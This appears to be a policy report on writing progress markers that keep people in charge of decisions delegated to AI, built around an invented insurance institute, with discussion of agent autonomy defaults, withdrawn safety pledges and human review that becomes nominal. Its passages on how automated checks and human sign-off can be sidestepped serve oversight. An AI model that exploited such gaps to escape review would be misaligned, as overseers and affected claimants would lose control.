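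They found that the markers did not follow the familiar sequence they had expected, in which people first gain knowledge, then change their attitudes and finally change their practice. Almost every marker described an action, and many combined knowledge, attitudes and practice. For example, a partner who attends an information session and asks questions is gaining knowledge, showing interest and taking action at the same time.

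Nyangaga and Schaeffer then sorted the markers again, by type of practice. In the first type, partners learn about the project and what it would mean for them. In the second, they take part and bring in others. In the third, they make the change permanent through rules, policies, budgets or habits. The first two types were the most common, and the third tended to come late in a set, though not always. One set, for an organisation's senior managers, began with a written communication policy and only later had the managers ask departments for their views.

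Nyangaga and Schaeffer studied plans and did not examine which markers the partners went on to meet, so the pattern may reflect how project teams imagine change more than how change happens. The sample was small and not random, and they drew up the new categories after seeing the data. They also acknowledge that the sorting was subjective and that some markers fitted two types.

The study is still useful as a prompt. Nyangaga and Schaeffer suggest that where to start depends on how far a partner already supports the aim, so an insurer that agrees with the institute could skip the introductory markers. The scarcity of the third type should also worry anyone who works on competitive delegation. A head of claims who gives handlers more time as a personal favour may leave, and a successor under pressure from rivals can quickly withdraw the extra time. A set of markers that includes no lasting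 rules or budgets would miss this weakness.

The sets were also less tidy than the manual suggests. They had between 7 and 19 markers, few used the three grades, and some named partners as broad as "communities" or "national governments". Experienced users evidently struggled to name a specific actor even when the method required it.

### Converting proposals into markers

Kulveit and colleagues group their proposals against gradual disempowerment under four headings: measuring it, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems of people and AI. The table shows whether a selection of these proposals meets the requirements for a progress marker.

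| Heading | Proposal | Is an actor named? | Is an action named? | Could an outsider observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | No | Yes | Only if firms open their records |
| Metrics | Track the complexity of legislation | No | Yes | Yes, because laws are public |
| Limits on AI influence | Mandate human oversight of critical decisions | Implied: legislators or regulators | Yes | The rule, but not the quality of oversight |
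| Limits on AI influence | Tax AI-generated revenue progressively | Implied: governments | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on AI influence | Cultural norms that support human agency | No | No | Only indirectly, through surveys |
| Stronger human influence | Require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable | No | Yes | Yes, by testing users |
| Stronger human influence | Make institutions more robust to human obsolescence | No | No | No |
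| System-wide alignment | Research how to maintain human values and agency in systems of people and AI | Implied: researchers | Yes, but open-ended | The papers, but not whether they help |

Kulveit and colleagues were setting out avenues for research and policy across whole societies, so they had no reason to name a head of claims. A programme has to fill in such gaps, and each addition is its own choice.

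The first metric converts well into a progress marker. The institute could write, "Every quarter, heads of claims publish how many refusals went out before a handler had opened the claimant's file." This names an actor and replaces "mainly make", which two people would count differently, with an event that claims software can log. It is narrower than the original, because a handler can open a file and still defer to the software. Few insurers would publish such a figure willingly, so it is a "love to see" marker.

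The marker on mandatory oversight needs a different actor, since legislators are not among the institute's partners. It could become "Professional bodies discipline members who sign a refusal without reading the claimant's file." An outsider could check this against published disciplinary decisions. The marker uses "discipline" rather than "prohibit" because a body can prohibit something in its code and never enforce the rule.

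Dyer warns against words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" because different people interpret them differently, and "highly understandable" has the same fault. A version for developers could read, "Product managers test each new release with claims handlers, and hold it back if handlers cannot explain its refusals to a claimant." An outsider could check this by asking for the test results or repeating the test.

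The institute cannot turn two other proposals into progress markers. Making institutions "more robust to human obsolescence" describes a condition, and writing a marker for it would require a theory of what makes an institution robust in this way. The institute could invent one, but it would then be testing its own idea under the proposal's name. The tax is unsuitable because none of the institute's partners sets taxes. A finance ministry could introduce it, and a programme that advised the ministry could write a good marker.

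Even the successful conversions have the same weakness as the originals. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more a firm gains by getting round it.

### Four common faults

"Human control is preserved" belongs in the vision because it describes a state of the world rather than anyone's actions, and every partner could agree to it without changing what it does. To turn it into a statement about behavior, the team has to ask who could lose control and when. For an agency, one such moment is when it buys a system, so the team could write "Contract managers reject bids that would stop the agency from changing the system's rules itself."

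"Firms value oversight" describes an attitude, which a firm can profess without spending anything. Nyangaga and Schaeffer report that Terry Smutylo, who co-wrote the manual, thinks any change in attitude that matters to a programme will show in what people do. The team should look for something a head of claims would do only if the attitude were real, usually something that costs money. One possibility is "Heads of claims keep handlers' time per file unchanged when faster software would let them cut it."

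The marker "Guidance is published" omits who publishes the guidance. If the institute does, this is the programme's own output, not an outcome. If a professional body does, the marker is legitimate but early, because members may ignore the guidance. A better marker describes use of the guidance, such as "Claims managers send disputed medical evidence to a handler, as the guidance recommends."

"A person signs off" is the hardest fault to spot because the marker specifies an actor and an action that anyone can verify, but a signature may show only formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same danger in government, where politicians might still nominally make decisions while AI systems advise them on what laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law says. Oversight boards could continue to exist without exercising real control. Nyangaga and Schaeffer's third type of marker,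 the rule or policy that makes a change permanent, is especially prone to this fault.

Counting how often handlers overturn the software is an improvement, but a low count may mean that the software is very good or that the handlers have stopped looking. A stronger marker would be "Claims managers slip test files with wrong recommendations into handlers' queues, and give handlers more time when they miss the errors." Handlers might learn to recognise the test files, but an insurer that did this would at least find out whether its handlers were still making decisions themselves.

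### The link test

A marker can satisfy all these rules and still have nothing to do with competitive delegation, so the institute needs one more test that is not in the manual. Beside each marker, the team writes which link in competitive delegation the marker would weaken, and how.

| Marker | Link it would weaken | How |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of claims publish how many refusals no handler had examined | Insurers drop human review because they believe their rivals have | They can check instead of guessing |
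| Professional bodies discipline members who sign without reading | Firms that delegate gain an advantage | An insurer that employs members gains less by rushing them |
| Product managers hold back releases that handlers cannot explain | Close oversight is slower than rivals will accept | Handlers need less time to check a refusal |
| Contract managers reject bids that take away control of the rules | Organisations give up authority to get the full benefit of AI | The agency can use the software and still change it |
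| Insurers answer complaints within ten days | None | Software could write every answer |

The last marker fails, although claimants would welcome quicker answers. Tracking the complexity of legislation also fails, because it would not change any insurer's reasons for delegating, though it may be a good way to measure whether citizens can follow the law. Early markers need some leniency, because a head of claims who hands over figures has not yet weakened any link. For these markers, the team can name the link that the step prepares it to weaken. If it cannot name one, the step is probably not progress.

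The test identifies irrelevant markers, but it cannot prove that the others will work, because the last column contains reasoning rather than evidence. A marker can also have the opposite of its intended effect. If handlers can check a refusal in half the time, a manager may double their caseload. If the published figures show that nine of the twelve insurers have already dropped human review, the other three will have their fears confirmed and may do the same. The institute should also write these possibilities beside the marker, and might ask insurers for their figures in confidence before encouraging anyone to publish them.

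## What to expect of AI developers

An insurer decides which claims to hand over to an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as giving answers), but it chooses among options that a developer has already built. The developer's product managers decide how much authority the agent starts with, what it records, and which of its actions a person can undo. Sales staff then tell the insurer what the product is for. If they promise that each handler will close more claims, a head of claims who keeps people in charge gives up part of what the insurer paid for.

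Defaults matter a great deal in competitive delegation because when a developer widens one, the software gains authority at every customer that has not chosen otherwise. Insurers can therefore end up delegating more without any of them deciding to go first, and some may not notice the change.

### How much authority agents have by default

The best public evidence comes from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users tired of the requests and stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggested that people still gave agents less freedom than the agents could handle, but that trust was growing. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions,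 and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which reports figures from the same research.

Six months later, Anthropic changed the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would run without asking the user to approve each action. An automated check looks for and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Administrators can set a different default for their whole organisation or turn the mode off. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before that changed.

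Anthropic defends the new default as safer, citing tests in which people missed most dangerous commands, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in a mode that skips all permission checks, so the new default may mean more checking for some users. Anthropic also promotes the mode as a way to increase output. Business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though this may partly reflect which customers chose the mode. Sales arguments like this still drive competitive delegation, because customers hear that they lose output by approving each action by hand.

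The announcement gives much less detail about records. The payroll company Gusto reports that the check blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, so it is possible to count blocks, but Anthropic does not explain what record of an agent's decisions a customer can keep. Anthropic itself can see a great deal. For a separate study of how people use Claude Code, it analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people.

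A programmer can often undo a mistake in code by restoring yesterday's version, but a claimant whose disability benefit is wrongly stopped may miss the rent before anyone corrects the mistake. The invented institute therefore concentrates on refusals and doesn't object to software that pays simple claims on its own.

### Markers for the two developers

For its two developers, the institute writes this outcome challenge:

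The institute intends to see developers that leave refusals of claims to a person unless the customer chooses otherwise, give customers a full record of who or what decided each one, and turn down sales that would leave a customer unable to take a decision back.

It then agrees eight progress markers with them.

| Grade | Progress marker | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | Product managers publish which kinds of claim the software can settle without a person on the day of installation | The list, which a tester can compare with a fresh installation |
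| Expect to see | Product managers warn customers before a release gives the software more authority | The dated notice, and customers' accounts of when it arrived |
| Like to see | Product managers ship the software with automatic refusals switched off | The settings of a fresh installation |
| Like to see | Engineers log what the software recommended, what the handler opened and who decided, and let customers export the log | The log of a test claim; real logs only if a customer shares them |
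| Like to see | Product managers test each release with claims handlers, and hold it back if handlers cannot explain its refusals | The test results, or a repeat of the test; a delay only if the developer announces it |
| Like to see | Sales staff quote the rate of wrong refusals alongside the number of claims closed per handler | Brochures, and bids for public contracts |
| Love to see | Executives write the log and the power to reverse decisions into every customer's contract | Contracts that agencies publish; an insurer's contract only if the insurer shows it |
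| Love to see | Executives refuse to supply configurations that leave a customer unable to take a decision back | A published list of such configurations, a failed attempt to set one up, or the account of a customer that the developer turned away |

The university group that tests claims software needs only a test copy from the developer to check the first and third markers. This makes them good early markers, although an insurer can change the software's settings soon after installation.

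The last marker, refusing certain configurations, is the hardest to meet. A developer might refuse to supply software that sends the letter refusing a claim and closes the file so that no handler can reopen it, or refuse to sell to an insurer that plans to dismiss every handler able to assess a claim unaided. To spot the second case, the developer would have to ask about the customer's staffing, which few suppliers do, and a customer it refused could go to a competitor. Current products are far from meeting this marker. In Claude Code, for example, the automated check never approves sending a company's secrets to an outside destination, but a user can switch to another mode to do it.

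### Scoring companies from outside

The institute can inspect a product, but it cannot attend the meeting where managers decide to ship it. Researchers who score the large developers cannot attend such meetings either.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two researchers separately scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

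A company with a low score may have kept its commitments without publishing anything about them, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies averaged 17% on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which does not match the company scores it reports.) Some of the eleven may not want to reveal their defences to potential thieves. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that make neither passed automatically.

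The scores also suggest which disclosures companies find easy. All 16 companies described what their models can do, and such descriptions help sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did, and they suggest that companies report after six months on the actions they took. The institute could ask its developers for a similar report.

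Repeated scoring can show companies moving backwards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31.

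Changes in method could explain part of the fall, because the team revised the indicators in 2025 and had to gather the information itself for six companies. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are firmer evidence of declining openness. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the three highest scores. Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and with what effects, which is what the institute most needs to know. More encouragingly, the three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, as the invented developers do.

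Companies have withdrawn policies as well as information. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The French developer Mistral, which came last in the index, objected that the approach penalises open models, and argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its customers can adapt the models and build in the controls they need. Whether or not this justifies a better score, it exposes a limit in the institute's markers, because a developer that hands over the model itself can publish sensible defaults but has no practical way to refuse a configuration later.

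### Whether company documents help outsiders

More disclosure would not necessarily help the people who oversee AI from outside. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) explores this through interviews with 19 people who had experience informing AI policy, 13 from civil society and six from law and regulation. In hour-long sessions between July and October 2023, participants described the information they would ideally want, then thought aloud as they read a real company document, such as a Google model card or Microsoft transparency note. They then discussed how companies could do better.

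The participants valued the documents but doubted the documents protected anyone. They thought the documents suited companies' needs better than the needs of people affected by the systems. One said, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." They suspected companies of documenting their most presentable systems and leaving out the ones that most needed scrutiny. A participant who read Meta's explanation of the Instagram feed wondered whether the company had picked a harmless rule as its example, and wanted to see all the rules. Several thought transparency was popular because it offended nobody, and that it often led to no further action. Others saw the warnings in Microsoft's notes as a way to make customers responsible for whatever went wrong.

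The study recorded participants' perceptions and did not measure whether the documents had prevented any harm. Sixteen of the participants worked in the United States. Kawakami and colleagues did the research at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was funding it. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may therefore have been friendlier to the industry than average, which makes the participants' criticism more striking.

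The institute can use the study to tighten its markers. The published list of defaults should cover every version that insurers still run and be clear enough for a claimant to understand. A line in the manual that tells insurers to correct their own mistakes should not count towards the last marker. Participants pointed out that company lawyers resist admitting to a known harm because it could create liability. Participants also wanted a safe way for companies to share unfinished systems. The university group could offer one by testing releases in confidence, although the public would then learn less.

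### A promise made and withdrawn

If a programme working with Anthropic had written the marker "Executives commit to stop training or releasing models when safeguards are not ready", it would have recorded the marker as met in September 2023, when the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In that policy, Anthropic committed to apply stricter safeguards once a model passed a set level of capability, and to pause if it could not put them in place. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause.

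Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, the capability levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, since even RAND considered the highest level of security unattainable at present. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* added that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

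The company replaced the pledge with public safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, say they first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. They prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also worry that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that the companies that copied its policy will weaken theirs without publishing anything in return.

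Williams and Freund also point to a footnote in the old policy, present from the second version, that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Programme staff who had read the footnote would have recorded the marker as only partly met.

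Other critics were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. In November, a day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

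"Quietly" does not fairly describe the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. Anthropic also keeps a public list of the policy's versions with marked copies showing the changes in most of them, though not in the version that dropped the pledge. The broader complaint is stronger. A commitment to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one partly because pausing might become too expensive. The company argues that falling behind would also be bad for safety, but that argument suits its commercial interests, and any competitor could make it too.

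Nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic held back anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in an essay that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in releasing new advanced models. Outsiders can't check either account because they don't have the original schedule. The delay came amid mounting criticism, and the company's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a promise, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if investors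 objected.

The promise and the delay are both outcomes, but a single marker for "commits to pause and does so" would have hidden that they diverged. The institute should use separate markers for promises and actions, so that it never treats a developer's published policy on reversals as a test of whether a handler can carry one out.

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge without anyone else's consent because it had made the pledge to the public. If a developer writes the power to reverse decisions into its contract with an agency, it needs the agency's consent to remove that power, at least until the contract ends. The institute therefore grades that marker "love to see", even though a promise on the developer's website might use the same words.

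## What to expect of organisations that use AI

A developer chooses how claims software behaves at installation, but the insurer's head of claims chooses which decisions to delegate to it and who may overrule it. The head of claims also sets caseloads and training, which determine whether handlers keep the time and skill to disagree with the software. An insurer might formally leave every refusal to a handler but double each handler's caseload, and so hand most refusals to the software without anyone having decided to.

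### Markers for the twelve insurers

The outcome challenge that the invented institute first drafted for insurers covered handlers' time, information and authority. It left out skill, and it took for granted that each insurer knew what it had delegated. The revised version reads:

> The institute intends to see insurers that know which claims decisions they have handed to software, and that take those decisions back when the software refuses valid claims. It also intends to see them give claims handlers the time, information and practice to judge each recommended refusal, and let handlers overturn it without asking a supervisor.

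The institute agrees eight progress markers with the insurers. Most of these markers would be easy to fake, so the institute also writes down how an insurer could meet each one in name only.

| Grade | Progress marker | What an outsider could ask for | How an insurer could meet it in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | Heads of claims keep a register of every decision the software makes or recommends, and name someone who can withdraw each one | The register, to compare with the software's settings | It lists products instead of decisions |
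| Expect to see | Claims managers count how often handlers overturn recommended refusals, and share the figures with the institute | Monthly counts for each type of claim | The count includes corrected names and addresses |
| Like to see | Heads of claims let handlers overturn a refusal without a supervisor's approval | The software's permissions, and handlers' own accounts | Handlers who overturn many refusals get worse appraisals |
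| Like to see | Claims managers base caseloads on the time it takes to read a file, and keep them there when the software gets faster | Caseloads before and after an upgrade | Handlers have the time on paper but spend it on other work |
| Like to see | Claims managers slip test files with wrong recommendations into handlers' queues, and give handlers more time when they miss the errors | The share of errors that handlers caught, and the caseloads that followed | The errors are too obvious to miss |
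| Like to see | Training managers have each handler decide some claims every month before seeing the recommendation | The log, which shows what the handler opened first | Handlers get only the simplest claims |
| Love to see | Heads of claims publish how many refusals went out before a handler had opened the claimant's file | The published figure, and a sample of logs | Handlers open each file and close it again |
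| Love to see | Heads of claims take a type of claim back from the software when they learn that it refuses valid claims, and reopen its earlier refusals | A dated decision, the new settings, and letters to claimants | The software gets the work back a month later |

The register comes early because an insurer cannot take back a decision it does not know it has delegated. Its accuracy depends on whoever fills it in. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City's annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools reached a record length in March 2026. State auditors noted that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so the longer list could reflect more AI or better reporting. An insurer's register is easier to check, because the settings in its software show what the software can do without a person.

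The marker about taking work back applies only when an organisation has reason to do so. An insurer whose software never refuses valid claims has no such reason, so the institute shouldn't count a blank entry as a failure. But it should find out early whether the insurer could take the work back if it needed to. Suppose the software settles 5,000 claims a month, each of which would take a handler half an hour. Taking them back would require 2,500 hours of work a month, or about 18 full-time staff. An insurer that has kept only five people with the right skills couldn't do it, even if its head of claims wanted to and its contract allowed it.

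### How review becomes nominal

Some of the most detailed measurements of human review come from software companies, where engineers check one another's proposed changes and each check leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The engineers reached the target in the tenth month.

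By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Each reviewer's load had roughly doubled, and the pattern of review had changed.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
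| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. This doesn't prove inattention, since a good change may need no comment, but the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

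If the company had used the marker "a person reviews each change", it would have recorded a decline from 89% to 68%. That decline understates the loss, because the share of changes that drew any written response fell by almost half. The company measured success by the number of completed changes, which did not reflect the shift.

The share of changes that engineers later reverted fell slightly, which is the most awkward finding for the institute. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. An insurer could reasonably ask why it should pay for careful human review if a company that cut back on it saw no harm.

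Part of the answer is that reverts are a crude measure. He and colleagues point out that they miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, so the result is evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. The equivalent measure for insurance, the rate of successful appeals, would be weaker still. A company often sees its own bad code fail, but a wrong refusal affects a claimant, who may not know that it was wrong or may be too ill to appeal. The institute should therefore not treat a low rate of successful appeals as evidence that refusals are sound.

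The software may also have been good enough. In that case, the commercial argument for dropping human review becomes stronger, and a marker that rests only on catching errors loses its purpose. The institute wants people to keep authority over claims so that they can notice when the rules are wrong and change them. This requires people who still understand claims, but perhaps not a handler on every file. Reading one refusal in ten carefully could preserve more authority than quickly clicking through all of them, provided the insurer chooses the sample at random and acts on what handlers find. He et al. similarly advise companies to set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, decide in advance which changes can go through without a person, and keep track of what people no longer look at.

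*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond one employer. It covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. But by June 2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest.

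For changes with no trace of AI, coverage held steady while comments fell by more than half. Some of those changes probably contained AI-written code that left no trace, and longer code would reduce comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful. Still, an organisation that tracked only coverage would have seen nothing unusual.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month, and they attracted slightly more comments. This suggests that reviewers approved AI's work with little scrutiny because they had too much to read, not because they trusted it. That is why the institute has a marker for caseloads as well as one for permission to overturn.

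### What an overturn rate can reveal

Handlers rarely comment on a refusal they accept, so an insurer will usually measure review by how often handlers overturn the software. That rate doesn't show how many mistakes they missed. Suppose the software at each of two insurers recommends 1,000 refusals, and handlers at each overturn 10, a rate of 1%. At one insurer the software made 10 mistakes and handlers caught them all. At the other it made 40, and 30 people with valid claims received a refusal.

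If *e* is the share of recommended refusals that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that handlers catch, and *f* is the share of correct refusals that they overturn by mistake, then:

overturn rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The insurer knows only the total on the left, which is the overturn rate. It can estimate the catch rate, *c*, by planting a known number of errors in test files and counting how many the handlers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, the catch rate is 60%. Assuming for simplicity that handlers never overturn a correct refusal, an overturn rate of 1% implies that the software was wrong about 17 times in 1,000, and that about seven of those wrong refusals reached claimants.

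With only fifty test files, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which would mean between about 4 and 12 wrong refusals per 1,000. Handlers will also catch fewer errors than the test suggests if the software's real errors are subtler than the planted ones, as when it misreads an ambiguous medical letter. When handlers decide a claim before seeing the software's recommendation, the insurer has a separate check, because it can compare the two answers and send disagreements to a senior colleague.

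The catch rate may be low. In the tests that Anthropic cited when it changed the default for its coding agent, people missed most dangerous commands. An insurer that got a similar result would have to choose between giving handlers more time and admitting that their approval adds little. The insurer meets the marker only if it gives them more time.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is an attempt to secure good practice in automated hiring. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. These requirements would make reasonable progress markers because they specify who must do what, and outsiders can look for evidence that it was done.

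About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The missing documents do not prove that any employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much influence each says its staff have. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer without posted documents has broken the law.

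The rule also gives employers a reason to have recruiters review the AI's output in name only. An employer that describes its recruiters as the real decision-makers may avoid the audit, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the description is true.

Even the audits that employers posted are hard to interpret. Nearly all reported that the tool selected the less favoured group at more than 80% of the rate of the most favoured. A rate below 80% is the usual American rule of thumb for suspecting discrimination. The law does not require employers to reach 80%, but a worse result could help someone sue. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain the good scores, since those with bad results had a reason to keep them private.

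The city's enforcement has not resolved the uncertainty. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the responsible department's enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Enforcement depended on complaints, but operators misrouted 75% of the auditors' test complaint calls to the city's hotline. The department found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

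To avoid some of these problems, the invented institute should ask each insurer for a register entry for every type of claim, including those with no software involved. If a type is missing, a reader can't tell whether people decide those claims or the insurer left them out. The institute should also have someone outside the team recheck a sample of its findings, because the 32 audits in New York looked almost faultless to one set of officials and seriously flawed to another.

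### Deployers' duties in the EU AI Act

European law addresses the quality of oversight, so it comes closer to what the institute wants. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or assists in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

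These duties are among the high-risk rules now postponed to December 2027. Under July's amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefit agency that installs software in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years longer to comply than one that installs it in January 2028.

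The Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, which Mondaq's *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management* describes as the only high-risk use specific to insurance. Software that handles private claims is not on the list. If the invented organisations were in the EU, the four agencies would probably have the Act's duties for high-risk uses, and the twelve insurers probably would not, at least for claims.

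Insurers still have to follow the rules of their own sector. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, explains in an opinion what it expects of their AI under those rules, including record-keeping and human oversight. The institute could cite the opinion when a head of claims asks why a register is needed.

The same July law weakened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A short course might satisfy the new duty even if handlers learned nothing from it. The institute's markers can make the wording on oversight more concrete. Test files measure a handler's competence, the software's permissions show their authority, and caseloads are a fair indication of their support.

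### When good practices take hold

Whether measures such as audits, training and ethics boards change anything depends heavily on the organisation that adopts them. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of public bodies, covering 75 such measures. It is a realist review, which examines why the same measure works in one setting and fails in another. For each measure, it records the setting, how staff responded and the result.

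Audits improved accountability where regulation was strong and the organisation had the capacity to follow up. In a fragmented organisation, an audit made the system more visible to outsiders but did not make anyone more accountable for it. Impact assessments often began well while teams were designing a system but became less effective as staff came to care more about completing the documents than acting on them.

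Training helped staff in some places to interpret an AI system's output, but in others it made them rely on the system more and oversee it less. Tools that explain the output could also increase reliance and weaken oversight when people lacked the knowledge to question the explanation. Training was more useful where roles were clear, because staff could then use their own judgement. The institute should therefore be cautious about offering courses to an insurer that has not yet let its handlers overturn the system's decisions.

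New committees and posts also needed real power to be effective. One employment service became fairer when experts checked its system every quarter, but ethics boards elsewhere could only advise. Technical staff often decided what an audit would examine, which left out people who knew the work. An insurer therefore has reason to let experienced claims handlers, rather than the software team, write the test files.

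The review also includes a warning about changing course too late. In Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, the authorities changed course only after a public backlash, when people had already suffered financial hardship. An insurer that decides in advance how many wrong refusals would lead it to take work back from AI is less likely to wait for a scandal.

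Gagua and colleagues coded failures of accountability 28 times and improvements 14 times, but these counts are a poor guide to the odds of success. The original studies seldom explained why a measure had worked, so the reviewers had to infer the reason, and researchers may prefer to study failures. Nine of the 21 studies came from Scandinavia, and none of the organisations faced competitors the way an insurer does.

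Their central finding nevertheless fits the evidence from software companies. Measures lasted when they became part of daily routines and somebody had the authority to act on the results. For the institute, the strongest sign of progress at an insurer may be a routine decision, such as a claims manager cutting handlers' caseloads by April after seeing that they missed half the planted errors in March.

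## What to expect of organisations that buy AI

The contract may make it hard for a claims manager to take work back from the software or find out why it refused a claim. For example, the supplier may own the logs or charge for each change to the rules. The procurer agrees to these terms before anyone uses the software on a real claim.

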